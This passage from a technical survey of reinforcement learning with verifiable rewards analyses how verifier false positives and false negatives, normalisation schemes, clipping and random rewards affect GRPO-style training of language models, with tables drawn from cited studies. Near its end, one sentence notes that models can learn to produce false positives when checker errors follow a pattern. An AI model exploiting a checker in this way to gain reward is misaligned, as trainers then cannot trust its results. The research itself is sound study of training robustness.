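Measured losses are often larger than these formulas suggest. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, whose main subject is a method for correcting the noise, also reports what happened without the correction. The runs used Dr. GRPO with five answers per question, a KL penalty of 0.01 and no ratio clipping. They lasted for ten passes over the training questions, with one run per setting. The false negative rate was always 0.1 above the false positive rate. Final accuracy, in percent, was:

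| Model and test | Correct rewards | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 71.1 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | – | 39.7 | – | 34.2 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | – | 51.0 | – | 52.6 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | – | 39.5 | – | 24.9 | – |

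The losses range from 0.2 to 30.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B lost less when the noise was higher, so random variation between single runs is probably at least as large as its losses.

Slower learning could explain the biggest losses. Under Dr. GRPO at J = 0.1, ten passes should achieve only as much as one pass with correct rewards. Slower learning is a weaker explanation at J = 0.8, where the runs had the equivalent of eight passes with correct rewards and still lost 3.2 and 5.6 points on GSM8K.

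A shorter experiment with Llama-3.2-1B also suggests that noise does more than delay training. After 50 steps without clipping, the model scored 51.3% at J = 0.7 and 41.8% at J = 0.3. If noise only slowed training, the noisier run would need 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as many steps, so it should have reached 51.3% by about step 117. The J = 0.3 run in the table above ended at only 50.2% after ten passes, which is roughly 1,170 steps if each batch holds 64 questions. These are single runs, but with only a delay, the noisier run should have been well above 51.3% by then.

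The lack of clipping may have contributed to the low scores. In the 50-step experiment, the usual clip range of 0.2 raised accuracy by about six to seven points. But the drop between J = 0.7 and J = 0.3 was similar, at 9.5 points without clipping and 8.4 with it. Clipping seems to help at every noise level tested rather than protect against noise in particular.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested "rate, not fate" in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They reasoned that if noise only slows learning, enough extra computation should make up for it. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.01. They combined six false positive rates with six false negative rates, each from 0 to 0.5, and sampled 8, 16 or 32 answers per question. Sampling more answers raised accuracy, but noisy training still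 scored lower. They conclude that computation can't replace a good checker.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the theory concerns the number of training steps and Mitsuhashi and colleagues limited every run to one pass over the data. More answers per question make each step more accurate but don't add steps. The researchers justify the single pass by saying that the reward plateaus well before the end of the run at all noise levels. Yet they report that runs with high error rates need considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy.

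Their statistical analysis can't show the gap closing either, because the formula they fitted to the scores assumes that each doubling of the number of answers has the same benefit at every noise level (estimated at 3.4 points for the larger model). In further runs with equal error rates, they sampled up to 64 answers. The larger model did better with 30% flips and 64 answers than with correct rewards and four answers, so extra sampling can apparently make up for a lot of noise, though this took 16 times as many answers. Each setting had only one run.

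### Whether normalisation cancels the noise

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, found almost no loss from flipping the rewards of 10% of answers and argues that GRPO exactly cancels the main effect of such flips. Hou trained OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on GSM8K for 80 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight answers per question. Correct rewards raised its test accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. Two runs with 10% flips reached 42.1% and 45.9%, achieving 91% and 106% of that gain. In the code experiments of the previous section, answer-level flips at the same rate lowered scores by three to five points.

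Runs with 30% flips can be compared with correct rewards only at step 60, on a separate set of 1,024 questions, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. Accuracy on these questions started at 42.3% and reached 51.7% with correct rewards. The two runs with 30% flips reached 48.1% and 50.1%, keeping 61% and 83% of the gain. There was only one run with correct rewards, so all of these percentages are uncertain.

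The same flips did far more damage when Hou used the checker to choose among 32 answers from the untrained model. Choosing with a perfect checker raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the checker's marks left 57% of that gain, and flipping 30% left 14%. Training averages over many marks (more than 20,000 in 80 steps), whereas a single false positive can decide which answer the checker selects.

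If each reward is flipped with probability f, the expected reward is f + (1 − 2f)·r, where r is the true reward. Hou argues that the factor 1 − 2f should cancel exactly, because shifting and rescaling the rewards doesn't affect GRPO's advantages.

Flips shrink the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers. GRPO would restore the gap if it normalised expected rewards, but it normalises the 0s and 1s that the checker assigns, and flips don't bring those values closer together. In a large group where half the answers are correct, the observed rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 whether or not 10% of them are flipped. Without flips, every correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and every wrong one gets −1, a gap of 2.0. With flips, a correct answer gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, which averages +0.8. Wrong answers average −0.8, so the gap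 falls to 1.6.

Normalisation leaves the 20% loss unchanged at a pass rate of 50% and increases it at other pass rates. At a pass rate of 90%, only 62% of the clean gap remains.

Adam, which Hou also points to, can recover only part of the loss from these flips, as with question-level flips. It would undo a uniform shrinkage of the gradients, but flips don't shrink them uniformly. In any group with mixed rewards, the squared advantages still add up to G, so the group pushes the model about as hard as before, but more of that push is in wrong directions.

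Slower learning could explain the small loss at 10% flips without any cancellation. After 80 steps, a model learning 20% more slowly would be where it would otherwise have been after 64. On the separate question set, the run with correct rewards gained only about one point between steps 60 and 80, so a delay of this size would hardly show.

There does seem to be some recovery at 30% flips. Hou also ran 80 steps with correct rewards and the learning rate cut to 30% of normal, which is roughly equivalent to 24 normal steps. If flips slowed training in proportion to J, 60 steps at J = 0.4 would also be equivalent to 24 normal steps. The low-learning-rate run gained about 3 points on the separate question set, while the two runs with 30% flips gained 5.8 and 7.8. So the flips appear to have slowed training less than J implies, although the comparison rests on three runs of one small model. Adam's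 rescaling is a likely reason.

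## Why false positives and false negatives do different damage

J treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. But in experiments that hold J fixed, models learn less from a checker that accepts wrong answers than from one that rejects correct ones. The main reason seems to be that these models solved fewer than half of their training problems. When most answers are wrong, a given false positive rate corrupts more rewards than an equal false negative rate. The theory predicts the opposite for questions that a model usually solves, but none of the experiments below isolates such questions.

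### Results at equal J

In their Python experiment, Rad and colleagues tested two checkers, both with J = 0.3. One rejected 70% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, while the other accepted 70% of wrong answers but rejected no correct ones. Over five runs each, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 16.0% with false negatives and to 14.6% with false positives, compared with 20.8% with correct rewards.

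Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, found the same order at much lower error rates. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model on mathematics, with eight answers per question. They used both GRPO and their own method, VEPO, which adds a bonus for less likely correct answers. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests, over three runs per setting, was:

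| Injected errors | J | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 48.4 | 50.6 |
| 5% false negatives | 0.95 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| 5% false positives | 0.95 | 47.6 | 49.6 |
| 10% false negatives | 0.90 | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| 10% false positives | 0.90 | 46.8 | 48.8 |

With GRPO, 10% false positives lowered the score by 1.6 points, and 10% false negatives lowered it by 0.6. The clean GRPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.46 points. If the noisy runs vary as much, the 95% interval for the one-point difference is about 0 to 2 points. False positives did more damage at both error rates and with both methods, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

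A larger set of runs can't show which type of error does more damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on code with 25 combinations of the two error rates, each from 5% to 50%. As explained earlier, swapping the two rates in their design leaves the distribution of updates unchanged, so both runs in a swapped pair should perform equally well. The 25 settings include ten such pairs. Within a pair, best scores differ by 1.3 points on average and by up to 2.6, and neither type of error consistently gives the higher score. These differences are mostly chance variation between single runs.

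The penalty for answers without code doesn't make the two kinds of error differ in effect. When only one kind of error affects a group, all the answers with code get the same reward, so rewards differ only between answers with and without code. That difference favors answers with code for both kinds of error.

### The effect of the pass rate

The FPR is a share of wrong answers, while the FNR is a share of correct ones. At the start of Rad and colleagues' experiment, about 87% of answers were wrong, so an FPR of 0.7 corrupted about 61% of all rewards, while an FNR of 0.7 corrupted only 9%.

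GRPO's advantages reflect this difference. In large groups, the average gap between correct and wrong answers is J/√(q(1 − q)), where q = FPR + J·s is the average observed reward. For the two checkers with J = 0.3, the gaps are:

| Pass rate | Correct rewards | False negatives only | False positives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 2.99 | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 0.68 | 1.76 |

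At a pass rate of 12.8%, the checker with false negatives rewards only 4% of answers, all of them correct, and GRPO gives such rare rewards a large advantage. The checker with false positives rewards 74% of answers, of which only 17% are correct. The situation reverses at a pass rate of 90%, where the checker with false positives withholds the reward from only 3% of answers, all of them wrong, and GRPO penalises them heavily.

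For small error rates, false negatives reduce the gap by a fraction of about FNR/(2(1 − s)), and false positives reduce it by about FPR/(2s). At a pass rate of 10%, a given FPR therefore does nine times as much damage as an equal FNR. This is because there are nine wrong answers for every correct one, so the FPR corrupts nine times as many rewards. Each incorrect reward does the same damage whichever kind of error it is.

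Fu and colleagues' results roughly fit this. In their VEPO runs, 28.6% of the training answers were correct in the first third of training and 45.1% in the last third. At the earlier rate, the formula gives a gap that is 7% smaller with 10% false negatives and 15% smaller with 10% false positives. At the later rate, the reductions are almost equal, at 9% and 10%. False positives should therefore do more harm, mainly early in training.

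The study also reports that 7.1% of groups had no correct answer early on, and 0.9% late. Those are almost exactly the shares we would expect if every question had the same pass rate. Real question sets usually contain some questions that are far too hard for the model, which should make groups with no correct answer more common. The study may have calculated the group figures from the pass rates instead of counting the groups.

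### Early and late training

Rad and colleagues found that false positives are worse, and they cite their law for the late stage of training as support. But under that law, the remaining error shrinks fastest when the checker never rejects a correct answer. The checker that makes only false positives should therefore do better, but it did worse in their experiment.

The law and the experiment don't contradict each other, because they concern different pass rates. The law describes a model that already solves a question almost every time, while the models in the experiment solved at most about 21% of the validation problems. Solving Rad and colleagues' equation for the two checkers with J = 0.3 gives these training times, as multiples of the time needed with correct rewards:

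| Rise in pass rate | False negatives only | False positives only |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% to 50% | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 50% to 90% | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% to 99% | 10 | 1.8 |

From 12.8% to 90%, the multiples are 2.8 for false negatives and 2.6 for false positives, so the two kinds of error would do about equal damage overall. False positives will look worse if the run stops early, and false negatives will look worse if it continues until the model rarely fails. Rad and colleagues' advice to worry more about false positives, which they base on their experiment, therefore applies mainly to hard questions.

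### Small groups

The formula J/√(q(1 − q)) assumes very large groups. Rad and colleagues treat the effect of smaller groups as random fluctuation around the path the formula predicts. But small groups also change the average, because a group whose rewards are all equal gives no signal.

Let σ̂ be the standard deviation of the rewards in the group that the model happens to produce. The average gap is then

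J · E[σ̂] / (q(1 − q))

In large groups, σ̂ is close to √(q(1 − q)) and the earlier formula returns. In small groups, σ̂ is often zero. At a pass rate of 12.8%, the two checkers with J = 0.3 give:

| Group size | Gap, false negatives only | Gap, false positives only | Groups without signal, false negatives only | Groups without signal, false positives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 93% | 61% |
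| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 86% | 30% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 73% | 9% |
| 16 | 1.02 | 0.65 | 53% | 1% |
| 32 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 29% | under 1% |
| Very large | 1.56 | 0.68 | 0% | 0% |

With two answers per question, the gap equals J for any mix of errors, because whenever only one answer is rewarded, the advantages are always +1 and −1. Larger groups help much more when the errors are false negatives, but with eight answers, as in Rad and colleagues' experiment, the gap is only modestly larger for false negatives than for false positives.

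Even with correct rewards, 33% of groups of eight answers would give no signal because they contain no correct answer. The checker with false negatives removes the signal from another 40% by rejecting every correct answer in them. Of the groups that still give a signal, 87% contain only one rewarded answer. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that updates from such groups are noisy because the push toward success depends on one sample.

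The checker with false positives leaves few groups without a training signal. But 35% of the groups that do give a signal contain no correct answer, so their updates only favour some wrong answers over others.

This difference matters because Adam's rescaling can partly make up for the smaller average gradient that silent groups cause, but it can't remove the extra noise from misleading groups. As a rough model of this rescaling, dividing each gap by the root-mean-square advantage gives 1.45 for false negatives and 0.63 for false positives, a ratio of 2.3. Without rescaling, the ratio is 1.25. Rad and colleagues measured gains of 3.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of about 1.8, which is between those two values.

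The match is only rough, because 12.8% is an average over easy and hard problems. A set with more very easy and very hard questions has more groups with identical rewards than the average pass rate implies. In Hou's runs on grade-school mathematics, for example, a uniform pass rate of 18.3% should give mixed rewards in about 80% of groups of eight, or 26 of the 32 groups in a batch. The first batches of two runs had 23 and 14.

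Clustered checker errors can also leave more groups without a learning signal. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* uses q^G + (1 − q)^G, the formula behind the percentages above, as a baseline for independent rewards at one level of difficulty. According to the same paper, a group without a signal can still change the model through the KL penalty. Neither Rad and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues used that penalty.

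Few experiments vary the group size, and none shows whether larger groups help more against false negatives. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of robot control with no injected errors, compared groups of 8, 16 and 32 while keeping the total at 512 attempts per update. Its method extracts a signal from groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. It helped most with groups of 8 and made almost no difference with groups of 32, which rarely have such uniform results. False negatives could keep uniform rewards common even in groups of 32. At a pass rate of 12.8%, every attempt gets the same reward in only about 1% of these groups when rewards are correct, compared with 29% at an FNR of 0.7.

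Mitsuhashi and colleagues varied group size together with both error rates, but their fitted formula assumes that larger groups help equally at every noise level, so it can't answer this question.

### Discarding silent groups

DAPO's filter replaces every group whose rewards are all the same. With the same two checkers and a pass rate of 12.8%, DAPO has to sample an average of 1.5 groups to fill one place in the batch when rewards are correct, 3.7 with false negatives, and 1.1 with false positives.

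However, false negatives do much less harm to each update. With false negatives, the average gap per kept group is 2.8, not far below the 3.4 that correct rewards would give. With false positives, it is only 0.66. Discarding silent groups therefore turns most of the damage from false negatives into extra sampling, which takes more computation but leaves a useful batch. It does almost nothing to reduce the damage from false positives, because a falsely rewarded answer makes an all-wrong group look informative.

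These calculations again assume that every question has the same pass rate. In practice, the replacements would come more often from questions of medium difficulty, so the filter also changes what the model trains on. Neither Rad and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report runs that combine the filter with unequal error rates.

### One incorrect reward in a uniform group

Normalization determines how strongly a single error can push the model. In the first section's example of eight wrong answers, a single false reward got an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO and 0.875 under Dr. GRPO. With an FPR of 0.1, 57% of such groups contain at least one false reward, and 38% contain exactly one.

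Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL), a 2026 method by Tajwar and colleagues, divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With one false reward the mean is 0.125, so the advantage becomes 7.

The mirror image is a question that the model always solves, where the checker rejects one of the eight correct answers:

| Method | One wrong answer accepted | The seven others | One correct answer rejected | The seven others |
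|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| MaxRL | +7 | −1 | −1 | +0.14 |

Dr. GRPO and GRPO treat the two errors symmetrically. MaxRL gives the false positive seven times as much weight as the false negative, because it is designed to learn as much as possible from rare successes.

A false reward can't lower the pass rate of a question the model never solves. If every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, the updates from false rewards also have no consistent direction. They do damage by adding noise to parameters that all questions share, and this noise can outweigh the signal from true rewards when correct answers are very rare. With one of the prompts that Hou tried, the model answered only 0.08% of questions correctly, so 99.4% of groups of eight contained no correct answer. A false positive rate of 0.1 would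 have given that model about 125 false rewards for every true one.

Normalization also affects the average gap on questions that the model sometimes solves. In large groups, the gap is J for Dr. GRPO and J/q for MaxRL. For the two checkers with J = 0.3, the share of the clean gap that remains is:

| Method | 12.8% pass rate, false negatives | 12.8% pass rate, false positives | 90% pass rate, false negatives | 90% pass rate, false positives |
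|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GRPO | 52% | 23% | 20% | 53% |
| MaxRL | 100% | 5% | 100% | 28% |

Under Dr. GRPO, the two errors differ only in how much noise they add. Under MaxRL, false negatives do no damage on average in large groups, because they shrink the reward of correct answers and the group mean by the same factor, and false positives are worse at every pass rate. Which error does more damage therefore depends on the pass rate only under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

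With correct rewards, the choice of normalization may hardly matter. Hou compared several variants, including Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, and their average final accuracies differed by at most four points. Only Dr. GRPO beat standard GRPO in both of its runs, by 0.3 and 1.8 points.

### MaxRL with flipped rewards

*MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, by Stanford students Budianu and Bejar, tested how fragile MaxRL is to incorrect rewards. A 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained for 50 steps, with 16 answers per question, to combine given numbers into a target number. Flipping 10% of the rewards lowered first-attempt accuracy from 51.3% to 29.8%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell only from 78% to 74%. The model could still find most solutions, but less reliably.

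These are single runs. Because of memory limits, the students computed each gradient from 8 of the 16 answers, including six rewarded ones where possible, which probably gives false positives extra influence. The students also don't report a noisy run with another algorithm on the same task.

Their other results suggest that false positives caused much of the damage. When they applied 10% flips to recorded answers from a similar model, 31% of MaxRL's gradient weight went to wrong answers that had received a reward. In another training run, they reduced the weight of groups with few rewards. At first, a group with one reward counted 1/256 as much as a group with four, and they loosened this restriction as training went on. First-attempt accuracy with 10% flips rose from 29.8% to 41.9%. On hard questions, a false positive has the most influence in groups with few rewards.

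Budianu and Bejar made a cleaner comparison in a small simulation, replacing the language model with a table of 48 questions and 12 possible answers to each. With 10% of rewards flipped, MaxRL's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 45.5%. They then added a simulated second checker with a 10% error rate and gave a reward only if both checkers accepted the answer. If the second checker errs equally often in both directions, this lowers the FPR from 10% to 1%, raises the FNR from 10% to 19%, and leaves J at 0.8. Accuracy still rose to 59.1%.

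With 5% flips, the second checker lowered J from 0.90 to 0.85, yet accuracy rose from 56.4% to 61.0%. J is therefore a poor guide to which checker is better for MaxRL, at least in this simulation. Another method in the simulation subtracts the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide by anything. With 10% flips, its accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 82.7%.

### Which errors real checkers make

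Real checkers often make mostly one kind of error. The rule-based mathematics checker described in the first section made only false negatives. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured several checkers that make mostly false positives. Public tests for code caught 82–91% of wrong programs, an FPR of 9–18%. Checks on the constraints of logic puzzles caught 35–56% of wrong answers. A language model that judged its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones, although its rejections were nearly always right. The paper therefore treats rejections as trustworthy and accepted answers as undecided.

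What counts as a false positive also depends on the goal. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. By that standard, even the clean runs by Fu and colleagues contained false positives, since in their blind audit about 7.5% of the correct answers from a GRPO-trained model had unsound reasoning.

The calculations above also assume random errors. If false positives follow a pattern, a model can learn to produce them, as Egashira and colleagues found, so an initially low FPR may rise during training.

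For random errors under GRPO, the small-rate formula suggests that the pass rate determines whether false positives or false negatives are more worth fixing. At a pass rate of s, one percentage point of FPR does as much damage as (1 − s)/s points of FNR, which is about seven points at a pass rate of 12.8% and a ninth of a point at 90%.

A second check on accepted answers removes false positives but adds false negatives, and should therefore help most on hard questions. On easier ones, it makes more sense to recheck the rejected answers. A tool called TinyV rechecks rejected answers in mathematics, and Plesner and colleagues cite its reported gains as evidence that reducing false negatives can help. This is plausible when the original checker is rule-based and accepts almost no wrong answers, as long as the second check doesn't accept many either.

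## Random rewards and the clipping explanation

A checker that tosses a coin has J = 0, so on average its rewards should teach a model nothing. In Rad and colleagues' runs on Python problems, such rewards changed accuracy by only 0.6 points. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that coin-toss rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Correct rewards raised it to 78.5%.

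Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to ratio clipping, which they think pushes the model toward what it already tends to write. Clipping is probably not the full explanation, because in later experiments the same model often improved when trained on random rewards without clipping.

### Coin-toss rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Shao and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions, and every answer got a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The optimiser divided these 1,024 answers into eight batches and made one update on each, with a clip range of 0.2. Training lasted 300 steps.

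Random rewards also raised accuracy on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, random rewards and the other unreliable rewards in the study changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. The model may already have seen some of the older problems. Accuracy rose on a third competition, AMC, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper's text repeats the MATH-500 figures for it.

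The result didn't depend on a reward probability of 0.5. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001, accuracy fluctuated for a while and then rose by 15 to 20 points. With a probability of 0, all advantages are zero and accuracy didn't change, so the gain does come from the updates.

Much of the gain came from a change in how the model writes its answers. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in words alone. Training on random rewards gradually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

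By step 150, the model solved 78 more of the 500 problems than at the start. It gained 64 of those 78 on the 142 problems where it had switched from words to code. On the 268 problems it answered with code both times, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.8%. Starting each answer with a sentence that announces a Python solution raised the untrained model's accuracy to 64.4%, so most of the gain was available without training.

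### Why the average update should be zero

With random rewards, every answer has an expected advantage of zero, because the coin toss ignores the answer and GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group. Random rewards don't help because most of the rewarded answers are correct, since most of the penalised answers would then be correct too.

Without clipping, a token contributes A·∇ρ to the update, where ∇ρ is the direction that raises the token's probability ratio ρ. Since the advantage A is independent of the token, the average contribution is E[A]·E[∇ρ] = 0. Individual updates still move the model, but not in a consistent direction.

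### How clipping could favour likely tokens

Clipping breaks this cancellation because it blocks positive and negative advantages in different places. Let μ be the average of the positive part of the advantage, counting negative advantages as zero. The negative part then averages −μ. With a fair coin and 16 answers, μ is about 0.48. Shao and colleagues derive these average gradients:

| Ratio ρ | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average gradient |
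|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − ε | Acts | Blocked | +μ∇ρ |
| Between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | Acts | Acts | 0 |
| Above 1 + ε | Blocked | Acts | −μ∇ρ |

Each answer is used in only one of a step's eight updates. Before that update, earlier updates on other answers may have moved the probability ratios of some of its tokens outside the clip range. The average gradient moves those ratios back toward the range, whether they are above or below it.

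That alone doesn't favour likely tokens. The asymmetry arises because unlikely tokens have a narrower clip range, as described in the first section. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. A token at 0.02 has a range of 0.016 to 0.024, and clipping pushes it down as soon as it passes 0.024. Shao and colleagues infer that the overall push favours likely tokens, which amounts to sharpening.

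Clipping also pushes the unlikely token up when its probability falls below 0.016, so the inference needs one more step. In log-odds, which give a fairer comparison of the two limits, the token reaches its upper limit after a rise of 0.19 and its lower limit after a fall of 0.23. The push is also 1.5 times as strong just above the range as just below it, because ∇ρ is proportional to ρ. Both effects favour pushing the unlikely token down. The likely token would have to fall by 0.98 in log-odds before clipping affected it, so it probably gains mainly because unlikely tokens lose probability.

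*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a compatible result for random rewards. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and it is zero if the model always writes the same thing. The paper proves that the lower clip limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it, so the net change depends on which limit has the stronger effect.

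### Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping

To test the explanation, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. The first was to delete it from the objective. The other two reduced each step to a single update, since clipping never takes effect when there is only one. They did this by enlarging the batches so that one update covered all 1,024 answers, or by sampling answers to only eight questions per step.

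With clipping, random rewards added about 21 points. None of the unclipped runs in the main comparison matched that gain within 650 steps, and their share of answers containing code didn't rise as it had with clipping. The average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, as the explanation predicts.

Repeated runs with different random seeds gave a less clear result. Without clipping in the objective, but with eight updates per step, accuracy varied greatly between runs. The average didn't improve, but some runs reached high accuracy. Runs with one update per step stayed near their starting accuracy.

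The single-update runs are a weaker test because they also made only an eighth as many updates per step. Still, 650 of their steps contain as many updates as 81 ordinary steps, and Shao and colleagues report clear gains for this model within the first 50 ordinary steps. The smaller number of updates therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The eight-update runs are the cleanest comparison because they differ from the standard setup only in clipping. They occasionally improved the model, so training on random rewards can improve a model without clipping, and clipping at most makes improvement more reliable.

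In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work. They present clipping bias as the explanation in the revised abstract of February 2026, though another group had challenged that explanation by then.

### How large the clipping term is

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping has too small an effect to produce the gain. For each answer, they compare the size of the unclipped objective (the sum of ρ·A over the answer's tokens) with the size of the correction from the upper clip limit. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. From this rate, they calculate that the unclipped objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction.

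The figure of 17 depends on no token having a probability below one in a million. A later entropy calculation in the same paper uses a minimum of one in ten million. With that value, the formula guarantees a ratio of only about 0.002, which is too low to rule anything out.

A rougher estimate still suggests that the correction is small. In the entropy calculation, the ratios of clipped tokens exceed the limit by about 10 on average. Since 0.1% of tokens are clipped, the excess comes to about 1% of the unclipped objective.

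A small correction can still matter if it is consistent. The unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, so its sum over n answers grows only in proportion to √n, while the sum of a consistent correction grows in proportion to n. If the correction is 1% as large as the noise, the two sums are equal in size after about 10,000 answers, or ten training steps. The bound therefore can't rule out Shao and colleagues' explanation.

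### Chen and colleagues' runs with and without clipping

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained the same model on the same questions, copying most of Shao and colleagues' settings, and repeated each condition several times. Accuracy often improved without clipping, but it declined in some runs with the usual clip range of 0.2.

Chen and colleagues also tried tighter clip ranges of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each. Some runs failed to improve, while the successful ones ended at about 70% whatever the range. A tighter range makes clipping act more often, so if clipping caused the gain, these runs should have improved more reliably or faster. The main reported difference was that the successful runs varied less.

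These results show that the gain can occur without clipping. Clipping may still have contributed in Shao and colleagues' runs, where the model improved consistently with clipping but only sometimes without it.

### What clipping does to entropy

Chen and colleagues do agree that clipping sharpens the model. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily in their clipped runs and rose in their unclipped ones.

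Entropy rises without clipping, even though the average update is zero, because random changes of equal size in opposite directions have unequal effects on entropy. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives one of them a probability of 0.95. Raising its log-odds by 1 brings the probability to 0.98, and lowering them by 1 brings it to 0.87. Entropy starts at 0.20 and moves to 0.09 or 0.38, which averages 0.24. Starting from an even split, either change would lower entropy.

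For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, Chen and colleagues prove that the sign of the average change depends on

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2p)·ln(p/(1 − p))

Entropy falls when Φ is positive, which holds for p between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises when the split is more uneven than that. The researchers estimated a general version of Φ for 500 training questions, sampling 64 answers to each from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The estimate was negative for 358 of the questions, which fits the rise in entropy in the unclipped runs.

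The theorem for clipped training adds a term that lowers entropy. With values close to those in the experiments, this term outweighs the rise in entropy from random changes. The proof treats an answer as a single token and includes only the upper clip limit, so the steady fall in entropy during the training runs is stronger evidence than the theorem.

### Why lower entropy need not raise accuracy

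Sharpening helps only when the model's most likely answer is correct. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time. On another, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Complete sharpening raises accuracy on the first question to 100% and lowers it to 0% on the second.

The same applies to ways of answering. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered with code more often than without it, and more accurately, so concentrating on code helped. A model that most often uses a poor approach would get worse.

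Chen and colleagues tested the link between entropy and accuracy by also training the model on past AIME problems, which are harder than the DeepScaleR set. All the runs used random rewards:

| Training questions | Clipping | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Yes | Falls | Improves in some runs, declines in others |
| DeepScaleR | No | Rises | Often improves |
| Past AIME problems | Yes | Falls | Wanders without a clear gain |
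| Past AIME problems | No | Rises | Improves in some runs, declines in others |

Accuracy sometimes improved while entropy rose and sometimes failed to improve while entropy fell, so a drop in entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for the gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain depends on how well the model already does on the training questions.

Experiments with correct rewards also show that sharpening can hurt. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on Codeforces programming problems. With a clip range of 0.2 on both sides, entropy fell steadily and test accuracy was poor. Widening the upper range to 0.28 made entropy rise and greatly improved accuracy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied both clip limits in training on mathematics and found that accuracy was lower both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large.

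Entropy may still be the wrong measure of the change that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A model could use code in nearly every answer while its wording becomes more varied, which would raise overall entropy. Chen and colleagues tracked entropy, not the share of answers with code. Their results are therefore evidence against general sharpening as the cause of the gain, but the model could also have shifted toward code in their unclipped runs.

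### Random drift as an alternative

Some runs might improve because random updates happened to push the model toward code. Shao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their successful unclipped runs, where noisy updates may have reinforced useful behaviors by chance.

Drift would also explain why the gains last. In Rad and colleagues' two-arm model, where the arms are code and words, random rewards change the log-odds of using code by a typical amount proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers with code. This changes p by an amount proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5, so p moves about a thirteenth as much per update at 95.6% as at 65%. Once nearly every answer contains code, random rewards rarely contrast code with words, so the model tends to keep using code. Shao and colleagues observed that accuracy stayed high once it had risen.

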